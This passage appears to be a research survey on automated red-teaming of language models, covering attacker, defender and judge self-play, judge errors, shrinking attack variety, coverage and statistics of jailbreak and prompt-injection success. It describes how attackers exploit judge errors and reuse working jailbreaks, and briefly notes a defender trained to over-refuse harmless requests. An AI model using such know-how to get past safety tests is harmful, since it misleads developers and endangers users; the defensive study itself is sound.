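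Developers can also attack a rubric before relying on it. In *RubricArmor* (2026), an attacker model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks, a separate judge checks whether the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. Confirmed cases then guide repairs to the rubric. This can close loopholes that the rubric's author missed, although the judge may also miss some defects.

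### How often model judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges with people on 6,642 replies to harmful requests. The replies came from four models under five kinds of attack, and one automated judge had flagged them all as harmful. People rated each reply from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Only 1,437 replies, about 22%, met that standard.

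The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to judge.

The sample included only replies that the first judge had flagged as unsafe. It left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify, so model judges may be more accurate on ordinary replies. But a red-teaming loop treats flagged replies as successful attacks, so errors among them directly affect training.

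Even the 22% may overstate the danger, because the human raters judged whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. Checking biology or chemistry instructions takes a specialist, while testers can check many cyber outputs by running them.

False alarms also distort comparisons between attacks. One of the five methods makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and counts as successful if the judge flags just one, so it can succeed through the judge's mistakes alone. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

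Adding more judges is a less reliable remedy, because a majority vote can cancel out errors that differ between judges but not errors they share. For some requests, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

### Training or replacing the judge

A fixed judge gives the attacker a fixed set of errors to exploit. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tries to avoid this by training the judge too. It starts the attacker, the defender and the judge, which it calls the evaluator, from the same Qwen3 model and updates them in turn. The evaluator sorts replies into three classes, and the defender gets a reward of −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

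The evaluator's training examples come from the attacks and replies that the other two models produce. Several outside models vote on whether each reply is safe, and others then assess how useful it is. On a test set of 3,000 examples, the evaluator's accuracy changed as follows:

| Size of model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion weights | 54.9% | 64.3% |
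| 14 billion weights | 97.0% | 98.2% |

All three evaluators improved, but the smallest still mislabeled more than four in ten examples. The scores may also overstate the evaluators' accuracy, because Tan and colleagues kept only test examples on which two automated labeling methods agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

The 14-billion-weight defender became much safer. On one public set of jailbreaks, attack success fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. It is unclear how much the evaluator's training contributed, because none of the comparison experiments froze the evaluator while the other two models kept learning. The evaluator of that size was already 97% accurate, so it had little room to improve. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify the evaluator's errors from one round to the next.

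Liu and colleagues tested a simpler change, replacing the judge. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights through self-play, once with a safety classifier called WildGuard as the judge and once with a newer one, Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard version did better than the WildGuard version on eight of 11 safety measures, the same on one and worse on two, with an average gain of 4.0%. On disguised harmful requests, for example, attack success was 86.4% before training, 48.9% after training with WildGuard and 44.1% after training with Qwen3Guard. Both measures that got worse involved harmless requests. On one, the share the model answered fell from 96.0% to 94.9%, so the newer judge seems to have made the defender slightly too strict.

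WildGuard helped score the final tests in both cases, and the version of the defender trained with Qwen3Guard scored better. This is good evidence that the gains do not come from the quirks of one classifier, because a defender that had only learned to exploit Qwen3Guard should have scored worse when WildGuard judged it. Errors that both classifiers share could still have affected the results.

It is unclear whether model judges will be good enough for much larger training loops. Guo and colleagues suggest that the attacker and defender may drift away from the real safety goal without rewards that a program can check, and that such rewards may be necessary as training grows. TriPlay-RL and Self-RedTeam both improved their defenders with model judges, but neither used a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

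### Why rare failures are the hardest to judge

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, and 10 of them cause real failures. The judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other attempts:

- Real failures flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Total flagged: about 109

Only 9 of the 109 flagged cases, or about 8%, are real. The judge still classifies about 99% of all attempts correctly, because nearly all of them are harmless and it passes most of those. The developer would measure an attack success rate of about 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%.

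The same judge works well when failures are common:

| Real failures in 10,000 attempts | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 100 | 1% |

As the defender improves, the loop moves down this table, with real failures becoming rarer and false alarms making up more of what the judge flags. If the developer trains on all 109 cases in the example, more than nine in ten will teach the defender to avoid a harmless reply. Those same cases will also teach the attacker to produce more false alarms, which may raise the judge's error rate above 1%.

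Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last real failure. If the judge caught all 10 failures, the share of flagged cases that were real would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless attempts, there would be about 10 false alarms and the share would be 47%. A program that checks for a definite outcome can sometimes get close to that low a false-alarm rate, but it will be harder to achieve with a model reading free text.

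People can also review the flagged cases. Reading 109 replies is far more practical than reading 10,000, and a careful reviewer could remove most of the false alarms before training. But the review would not find the one real failure that the judge missed, because it is among the 9,891 attempts that were not flagged. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

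A judge that misses one failure in 10 may be acceptable for offensive language, but when the failures involve help with a weapon, the missed one could be the most serious of the 10. The developer can lower the judge's threshold to catch more failures, but will then usually have more false alarms to review.

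## Whether the attacker keeps finding new kinds of attack

Even with a perfect judge, an attacker can earn full reward by repeating one attack that works. The newspaper then learns about only one weakness in its chatbot, even if it pays for thousands of attempts. Researchers therefore measure how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

### Different wording and different strategy

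An attacker that sends 50 rewordings of a request for the crossword solution has varied only its wording. Requesting a hint, or sending a trivia question with the same answer, would be a different strategy. A chatbot that has learned to refuse all 50 rewordings may still reveal the solution in a hint.

Researchers mostly measure variety in one of these ways:

- **Word overlap.** A score called Self-BLEU counts the short word sequences that attacks share. A lower score means more variety, but rephrasing the same attack is enough to lower it.
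- **Distance in meaning.** A separate model turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Researchers then average the distances between pairs of attacks.
- **Strategy labels.** A person or a model assigns each attack to a named strategy, and researchers calculate how evenly the attacks are spread.

For the labels, a common summary is the effective number of strategies, 2^H, where H is the entropy:

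H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy i. If an attacker uses four strategies equally often, H is 2 and the effective number is 4. If it uses one of the four 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the effective number falls to about 1.8, even though all four still appear.

Different measures of variety can give different results. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks can have embeddings that are far apart even when they share a style and aim to cause the same kind of harm. Variety also does not guarantee success. *OpenRT* (2026), a comparison of many automated methods, found that some methods that produced little variety succeeded far more often than some that produced a lot.

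### Why rewarding success leads to repetition

Suppose the newspaper's attacker uses strategies A and B equally often, and A works 75% of the time and B 25%. In a typical group of eight attempts, A succeeds in three of its four and B in one of its four. The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages add up to +2 for A and −2 for B, so training makes the attacker use A more often and B less often.

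If this continues until the attacker uses only A, its success rate rises from 50% to 75%, which counts as an improvement by the measure used in training. But the newspaper no longer sees a strategy that works one time in four. This is called mode collapse, in which a model that could produce many kinds of output ends up producing only a few.

In self-play, a defender that learns can counteract this narrowing. Once the chatbot resists A nine times out of ten, B becomes the better strategy and training should favor it. But the attacker has to try B before training can reward it. If B has shrunk to one attempt in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain it, so training may have few chances to reinforce it.

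### What a narrow attacker hides

If the attacker uses only A, the newspaper can train its chatbot until the attacker almost never wins, but B will still work a quarter of the time. In *Peer Pressure*, an Amazon project on code security, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem. The defender's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so it cannot show whether the defender has become stronger or the attacker has stalled. They instead measured progress against an outside attacker and against saved versions of earlier opponents.

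Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained a Qwen defender with 7 billion parameters against an attacker with 14 billion, then tested it on four public sets of harmful requests. One of these sets, DAN, consists of jailbreaks that people had shared online.

| Test set | Attack success before | Attack success after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
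| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would overestimate the defender's robustness. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that it did worse on DAN because its attacker had used too narrow a set of attacks. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second defender against a more varied attacker. A rival co-training method called AdvGame reduced the same model's DAN rate to 10.3%, so co-training does not inherently cause the weakness.

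### Self-play compared with a fixed defender

Self-RedTeam provides the best evidence that self-play keeps attacks varied. Its attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. To check whether the difference went beyond rephrasing, Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from each attacker late in training, all based on the same set of requests. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assign each attack to one of 35 published tactics.

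| | Self-play | Attacker trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Entropy (H) | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The attacker trained alone also kept returning to a few topics, whatever request it started from. The gap was smaller for harmless requests, where the effective number of tactics was about 4.9 for self-play and 3.3 for the attacker trained alone.

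Self-play seems to have mostly preserved variety, adding only a little. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights and its refusals removed, variety in meaning rose only 4.1%, from 0.832 before training to 0.866 after self-play. Most of the 17.8% gap between the two attackers therefore probably reflects variety that the other attacker lost.

A learning defender was not enough on its own to keep the attacks varied, either. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that the attacker and defender each do before writing, self-play produced the least varied attacks of any version they compared. They credit co-evolution for the variety, but this result suggests that the attacker also needs to plan before it writes.

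Their evidence that the attacks are new is weaker. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The untrained model's perplexity was 24.74 on attacks from one self-play version, compared with 8.62 on a second set. The main text attributes the second set to the attacker trained alone, while the appendix attributes it to the untrained model. If the appendix is right, the difference is unsurprising, because a model usually predicts its own writing better than another model's.

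### Co-training with GRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in June 2026. They reported that co-training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against its group's average, tends to collapse the variety of attacks.

Their detailed measurements, however, come from attackers trained alone. Each was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that trained for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1. They compared ordinary training with two remedies designed to stop the attacker's word choices from becoming too predictable. One adds a bonus to the training objective for less predictable wording, and the other rebalances the training updates. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test request:

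| | No remedy | Bonus | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both variety scores somewhat but lowered attack success by about 10 points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found mostly the same few approaches with new surface details. A larger bonus made the attacker's text incoherent. They concluded that the collapse happens in the choice of strategy, so a remedy that works on individual words does not fix it. They suggested rewarding the attacker for strategies it has not recently used, but did not test this.

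These measurements agree with Self-RedTeam's, since in both projects an attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using a narrow range of attacks. The measurements do not show how much variety the attacker lost in training, because the comparison did not include an untrained attacker.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured variety during co-training itself. This Microsoft experiment paired a 14-billion-weight Qwen attacker with a smaller Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, as the defender. In each of three runs, the attacker had 24 updates and the defender 12, and the attacker's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. At each checkpoint the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests. The main measure was:

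variety retained = average distance between the trained attacker's attacks ÷ average distance between the untrained attacker's attacks

The distances are between attacks on the same request. A value of 1 means no change, and Tava counted a run as having lost variety if the value and its whole margin of error were below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. All three runs met that standard at the end:

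| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Variety retained, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Share of successes from the most common strategy | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Runs 1 and 3 retained the same amount of variety by the main measure, the distance score, but run 1 relied on one strategy for 79% of its successes while run 3 spread nearly all of its successes across four. The distance score did not reflect this difference, which would matter a great deal to a developer. The strategy labels are also imperfect, because they come from the same embedding model as the distances and nobody checked them by hand.

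Length accounts for some of the apparent loss. Even before training, longer attacks tended to be more similar in meaning, and in two runs the average attack roughly doubled in length. Among attacks of similar length, the loss is smaller, at about 30%. Tava added that comparison after designing the experiment, and its margins of error extend above 0.75 in all three runs.

The result also depends on when variety is measured. In run 1, variety rose to 1.41 times its starting value after one update, and in run 2 it rose to 1.66 times after two. Anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that co-training makes attacks more varied. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that all three runs had fallen below 0.75 times their starting values, even allowing for the margins of error. Stopping at that point may make the final figures look somewhat more certain than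 they are.

The experiment shows that an attacker's attacks can become less varied while the defender is learning. It had no comparison run with a frozen defender, so co-training may have caused this loss of variety or slowed it.

### One defender or many

When OpenAI trained GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that the collapse they saw with a single defender was less of a problem with many, especially when each was robust to different attacks. They report that the final model's attacks were highly varied, even within one scenario, but they judged this by reading the attacks and published no score to compare with the smaller studies.

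In the experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks found on one defender often failed on the other eight, which showed that the attacker had learned to specialize. But an attacker could produce this result by repeating a single strategy against each defender, as long as the strategy differed between defenders, so the result does not show that the attacks on any one defender were varied. Because the defenders were frozen, the experiment also does not show whether the attacker would keep finding new strategies as a defender improved. It does show that a developer cannot assume that attacks found on one model will reveal the weaknesses of another.

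Pahwa and colleagues used a related design to train four attackers and four defenders, all small Qwen models with different added weights. The attackers hid known kinds of security flaw in code changes, and the defenders reviewed the changes. Every 50 rounds, the system replaced the least fit model with a variation or combination of others. Fitness depended on a model's results and on how much it differed from its nearest peer.

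When Pahwa and colleagues removed this selection, the attackers' strategies covered 3.2 of six dimensions of variety instead of 5.4, and the defender's accuracy on unfamiliar applications fell by 1.2 points. Having several attackers was therefore not enough to keep them different from one another. Accuracy fell much less than variety did, which suggests that much of the extra variety taught the defender little about those applications.

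A simpler option is to train several attackers separately and pool their attacks. According to *SEMA* (2026), a project on longer jailbreak conversations, a single trained attacker tends to settle into a narrow style, but separate training runs settle into noticeably different styles. The final strategy mixes in Tava's three runs also differed. However, another run may not find anything new.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

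An attacker can also change strategy repeatedly while using only one at a time. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate fall when the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recover when the attacker found another. The attacks were simple at first and became more complex. This variety over time makes the defender robust only if it can still resist the earlier strategies.

Their test with saved models addresses part of this concern, because later attackers were better against nearly every defender, including earlier ones. But an attacker could have lost every earlier strategy and still beat old defenders with one new attack that works on all of them. The test therefore shows that attackers became more skilled, but not whether their range of strategies grew or shrank. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained alone were more likely to collapse, but did not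 publish those results.

*CoER* (2026), a project on indirect prompt injection, tried to prevent forgetting by keeping earlier opponents in training. One version also trained the current defender against earlier attackers, a second also trained the current attacker against earlier defenders, and a third did both. Over 1,187 test cases, the third version's defender safely completed 23 more tasks than the first version's and 17 more than the second's, gains of less than two percentage points. The third version also produced the strongest attacker. Each version had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

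### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison:

| Study | Attacker | Requests or tasks in training | What the attacker's reward includes | How researchers judged variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion weights | 26,000 requests, half of them harmless | Success, wrongful refusals and keeping the original intent | Word overlap, distance in meaning, tactic labels |
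| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 14 billion weights in the variety tests | Part of a public set of 520 harmful requests | Success and the quality of the prompt | Word overlap, distance in meaning, reading |
| Tava | 14 billion weights | 96 harmful requests per run | Success only | Distance in meaning, strategy labels |
| Wallace and colleagues | Started from GPT-5.5 | A wide range of agent tasks and conversations | Success with a valid attack | Reading, and tests across defenders |

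Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed varied with small models, while variety collapsed in OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender. Model size alone therefore does not explain the results.

The rewards may matter more. Self-RedTeam's attacker can win by drawing out a harmful answer or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so a single strategy is less likely to be best for both. Tava's attacker can win only by drawing out a harmful answer. But the reward cannot fully explain the difference, because Self-RedTeam's attacker collapsed when it trained alone. None of the four projects describes a direct reward for trying something new.

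The studies probably disagree partly because they measured diversity differently. Tava, like Bullwinkel and colleagues, compared several attacks on the same request. Liu and colleagues appear to have compared attacks on many different requests. Those attacks would be far apart in meaning even if the attacker used one strategy for all of them. Liu and colleagues' tactic labels are better evidence, since a change of subject should not change the label.

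The training methods also differ. Self-RedTeam compares each attempt's score with scores from the whole batch, while GRPO compares it with other attempts at the same request. GRPO could make collapse more likely, but no published experiment has trained the same models on the same requests with both methods. A test that used GRPO throughout and changed only whether the defender learns would show whether Tava's result contradicts Self-RedTeam's.

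On present evidence, training against one fixed defender narrows the range of attacks the attacker finds. A defender that also learns can help but does not reliably prevent this narrowing. Using many defenders looks promising, though the largest project to try it has not published a measure of how varied its attacks were.

### Variety within the designers' choices

All of these studies measure variety among the goals and settings their designers supplied. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites requests from a dataset, and GPT-Red receives its goal and the place where its attack will go. Pahwa and colleagues state this limit most directly, saying that their attackers learn new ways to hide known kinds of flaw but cannot add kinds the researchers did not include. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not cover.

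The labels have the same limit. If a model must choose from 35 tactics, it will either put a 36th under the nearest heading or fail to recognize it. *MAGIC* (2026), another co-training project, reports that its attacker developed combinations of strategies it had not seen before. A system that gives each attack one label would record such a combination as an old strategy.

A gap in the subjects tested is harder to notice than a gap in the attacker's strategies. Tava, for example, removed the chemical and biological category from a planned second test set. An attacker could be just as varied on the remaining requests, and its score would be the same whether the defender handled chemical and biological requests safely or failed on all of them.

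## What coverage means and what a low failure rate proves

An attack success rate applies only to what the test included. Coverage describes which harmful goals the attacker pursued, which kinds of attack it used, in which settings, and how many attempts it had. If coverage is poor, a low success rate may only mean that the attacker never tried an attack that would have worked.

### Four kinds of coverage

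| Kind of coverage | What varies | A gap in the newspaper's test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | What the attacker wants the model to do | The attacker asks for the crossword solution but never for subscribers' addresses |
| Kinds of attack | The strategy | The attacker demands the solution but never asks for a hint |
| Settings | Chat or agent, language, text or images | The attacker writes only in English, but the chatbot also answers in Spanish |
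| Attack budget | The number of attempts | The attacker has 10 attempts, but a determined reader might make 1,000 |

A test can have excellent coverage of one kind and poor coverage of another. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the testing company Gray Swan's public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, includes a November 2026 competition in which people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, a number few tests exceed. But the tracker's four catastrophic risk areas are chemical misuse, biological misuse, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no category for radiological or nuclear weapons, and more attempts at the existing goals would not fill that gap.

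The attack budget can change the result even when the attack stays the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests in plain wording. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods found a success, so a developer who stopped there would have reported a failure rate of zero. They then collected 100 responses to each request without changing the wording. A model judge, which rated how specific and convincing the answers were, found at least one success for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some responses were incoherent or off topic, and 100 responses give a judge more chances for a false alarm.

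### Why nobody can calculate a percentage

A developer would need a full list of possible attacks to say that a test covers 80% of them, and no such list exists. People can ask a model for anything they can put into words, and they keep inventing new ways to ask. An early version of GPT-Red also found a new family of direct prompt injections that, according to OpenAI, succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Just before that discovery, a test of every known kind of attack would have seemed complete but would have missed these injections.

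Even a list of known possibilities quickly becomes too long to test. Fifty harmful goals, 35 tactics, 10 languages and four types of product make 70,000 combinations. Testing each combination 100 times would take 7 million attempts, more than all participants combined made in Gray Swan's November competition.

The percentage would also depend on how the testers divided up the list. If they merged 10 languages into "English" and "other", the language coverage of a test in English and Spanish would rise from 20% to 100% with no new attempts. Some combinations also matter more than others, so a test that covered 99% of them could still miss the most important one.

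In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) propose that testers state what counts as success, what range of goals the test draws from, and what conditions the attacker works under, including its resources and information. The success rate is then an estimate for those conditions only. They compare the usual practice to a medical study that judges a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

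A published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers had collected 392 responses to each request for the first method but only one final response for the second. The two rates therefore measured different things, and the gap between them does not show which method was better.

### How attempts add up

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

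1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts produce at least one success about 98% of the time, which helps explain the 89% in the jailbreak comparison.

The formula can also make a very low failure rate look much less comforting. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If that were the chance on every attempt, the results would be:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
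|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

This table is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and vary in their chance of success. The 0.05% is an average, so GPT-5.6 might fail occasionally in every scenario, or often in a few and never in the rest.

Attackers also learn from their failures. When GPT-Red revises an attack after seeing the defender's response, its next attempt may be more likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues had it attack a coding agent on 10 data-theft tasks, and let it choose which task to try and carry lessons between attempts. GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder tasks. GPT-5.5, with the same tools, did about as well on the easier ones but then stalled, so a formula with one fixed p cannot describe either attacker.

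Once an attack works, people can also reuse it. In Gray Swan's November competition, 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them (26%) succeeded. Many participants probably made just a few attempts, which would partly explain why so few succeeded. But those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each, which suggests that a minority found something that worked and kept using it.

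An attacker can even practice on a different model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's competitions, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. An attacker with a collection of such attacks may succeed on the first attempt against a new target.

Dependence can also help the defender. If a developer bans an account after 20 suspicious messages, the attacker may never make the other 9,980 attempts. The formula can therefore overstate or understate the real risk.

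### One success rate, several possible risks

A result OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra shows how much an average can leave out. Gray Swan tested the model, with its safeguards on, against 1,810 prompt injections selected from its competitions earlier in 2026. The scenarios covered coding, tool use and computer use, and the harms included stolen data and unauthorized payments. Gray Swan's results suggest that an attacker with up to 15 tries at a scenario would succeed about 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

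This is a substantial improvement on the same test. But the 8.5% could come from very different patterns of risk:

- **Equal risk.** Every scenario has about a 0.6% chance of failure on each attempt.
- **Some risk.** One scenario in five has about a 3.6% chance of failure on each attempt, and the rest never fail.
- **All or nothing.** In 8.5% of scenarios the model always fails, and in the rest it never does.

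All three give the same result at 15 attempts, but not at other budgets:

| Attempts per scenario | Equal risk | Some risk | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 45% | 20% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | More than 99% | 20% | 8.5% |

If a model always fails in a few scenarios, the developer can look for what those scenarios have in common and fix it. If every scenario instead carries a small risk, limiting the number of attempts may help more.

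OpenAI's chart also shows success rates within one and 10 attempts, which can rule out some patterns. An all-or-nothing model would give the same rate at all three attempt limits. But the equal-risk and some-risk models give nearly the same rates at one attempt and at 15, so a test would have to allow more attempts to tell them apart.

The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than four percentage points. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. These figures count single attempts, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.5%.

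### Predicting the results of larger tests

Testing every scenario 1,000 times is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict what would happen from smaller tests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the fact that some requests are much riskier than others. They try each request n times, estimate how the risk varies, and use this formula for a larger number of attempts, N:

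success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The number α depends on how many requests have a risk close to zero. If many do, α is small and success grows slowly, because extra attempts help little with requests that almost never work.

For example, suppose 20% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. The formula predicts that about 60% will succeed within 1,000 attempts if α is 0.3, and about 36% if α is 0.1. If every request had the same chance of succeeding on each attempt, 89% would succeed within 1,000.

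Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate of success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of no more than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against one OpenAI model, one attack succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often within 15 attempts.

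Nguyen and colleagues saw an even larger reversal. On one model, the first of two attack methods led the second by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when both had at most five responses per request. They had also changed how the first method searched, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal. But a developer who compares attacks at only one budget could easily train against the wrong attack.

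It is less clear how far such predictions can reach. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), earlier researchers found that average success followed a power law both on math problems and in jailbreaks, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the remaining gap to full success by roughly the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is so clean for jailbreaks and suggests that limited dataset size produced part of the apparent change at large budgets. A curve that fits the first 100 attempts well may therefore be wrong at 100,000.

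In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic-led project, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the riskiest requests instead of the average. They point out that a test may contain a few thousand requests, while a popular model receives billions a day. A model that looks safe in the test may then fail after release simply because so many more people use it.

The method estimates how likely each test request is to produce the harmful output, even if it has not yet done so. It then uses the 10 riskiest requests to project how risky the worst request would be in a larger sample. In misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a problem, but a forecast of 1% could still mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across tests of this kind, the method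 underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative.

Feng et al. and Jones et al. both assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. Feng et al. warn that their estimates may change if the requests do, and Jones et al. limited their misuse tests to attackers who do not adapt. Neither method can predict how well a kind of attack will work if it was left out of the test.

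### What no failures in 1,000 trials proves

Even if a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

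(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the newspaper's 1,000 trials were really 20 attacks with 50 rewordings each, and that a chatbot that resists one wording of an attack nearly always resists the others. The test then has closer to 20 independent trials than 1,000, and the limit is about 14%. A safety claim can therefore look much stronger than it is when the attacks vary little.

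An even more serious limit is that the rule applies only to the kind of input the test sampled. Suppose one in 10,000 of the attacker's messages would make the newspaper's chatbot reveal the solution. A test of 1,000 messages would most likely find no failures, and applying the rule would correctly give a failure rate below 0.3%. But if one reader finds a message that works and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate among their messages could be close to 100%, even though the chatbot has not changed.

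Statistical limits of this kind work well in factories, where defects don't depend on which parts the inspector checks. They are less reliable against an adversary, who chooses the inputs and has every reason to choose ones the developer did not test.

OpenAI tested Astra against known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and it then added protections against them. The earlier result of zero applied to known attacks and their variations, but not to new ones.

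### Two jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used two main designs to test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. In the static test, OpenAI gave every model the same fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote these prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from a held-out attacker, whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training.

Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3% of the prompts, depending on the category, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% to 59.0%. OpenAI notes that low scores for the older models are expected, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat those models. For the same reason, the comparison probably exaggerates how much safer Astra is in general. Attacks that GPT-Red's training found on one model often failed on others, so some of these prompts may fail against Astra only because they exploit weaknesses specific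 to older models.

The held-out attacker makes the test more convincing because Astra could not have learned its habits. OpenAI's published scores combine both halves, but they put an upper limit on Astra's failure rate on the held-out half. In its lowest-scoring category, Astra failed on 8.5% of prompts. If all those failures came from the held-out half, its failure rate there would be 17%. That is still much better than the older models' results, though a developer would want to know whether the figure was 17% or 8.5%.

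OpenAI also gives confidence intervals for the scores, such as 88.4% to 94.4% for the 91.5% score. These intervals show how much a score might vary with a different sample of similar prompts, but not how Astra would do against a different kind of attack.

In the multi-turn test, the attackers can adapt their approach to Astra's answers during a conversation, so this test avoids the main weakness of the static one. OpenAI held these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against.

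The scoring is also stricter. With a budget of n attempts, Astra succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model faces 100 goals with 50 attempts at each, and gives unsafe help once for 60 of the goals, it has responded safely in 98.8% of attempts, but its worst-case score is only 40%. The worst-case score is more useful for assessing serious misuse, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work. However, it also magnifies the judge's errors, since a single false alarm makes the model fail the whole goal.

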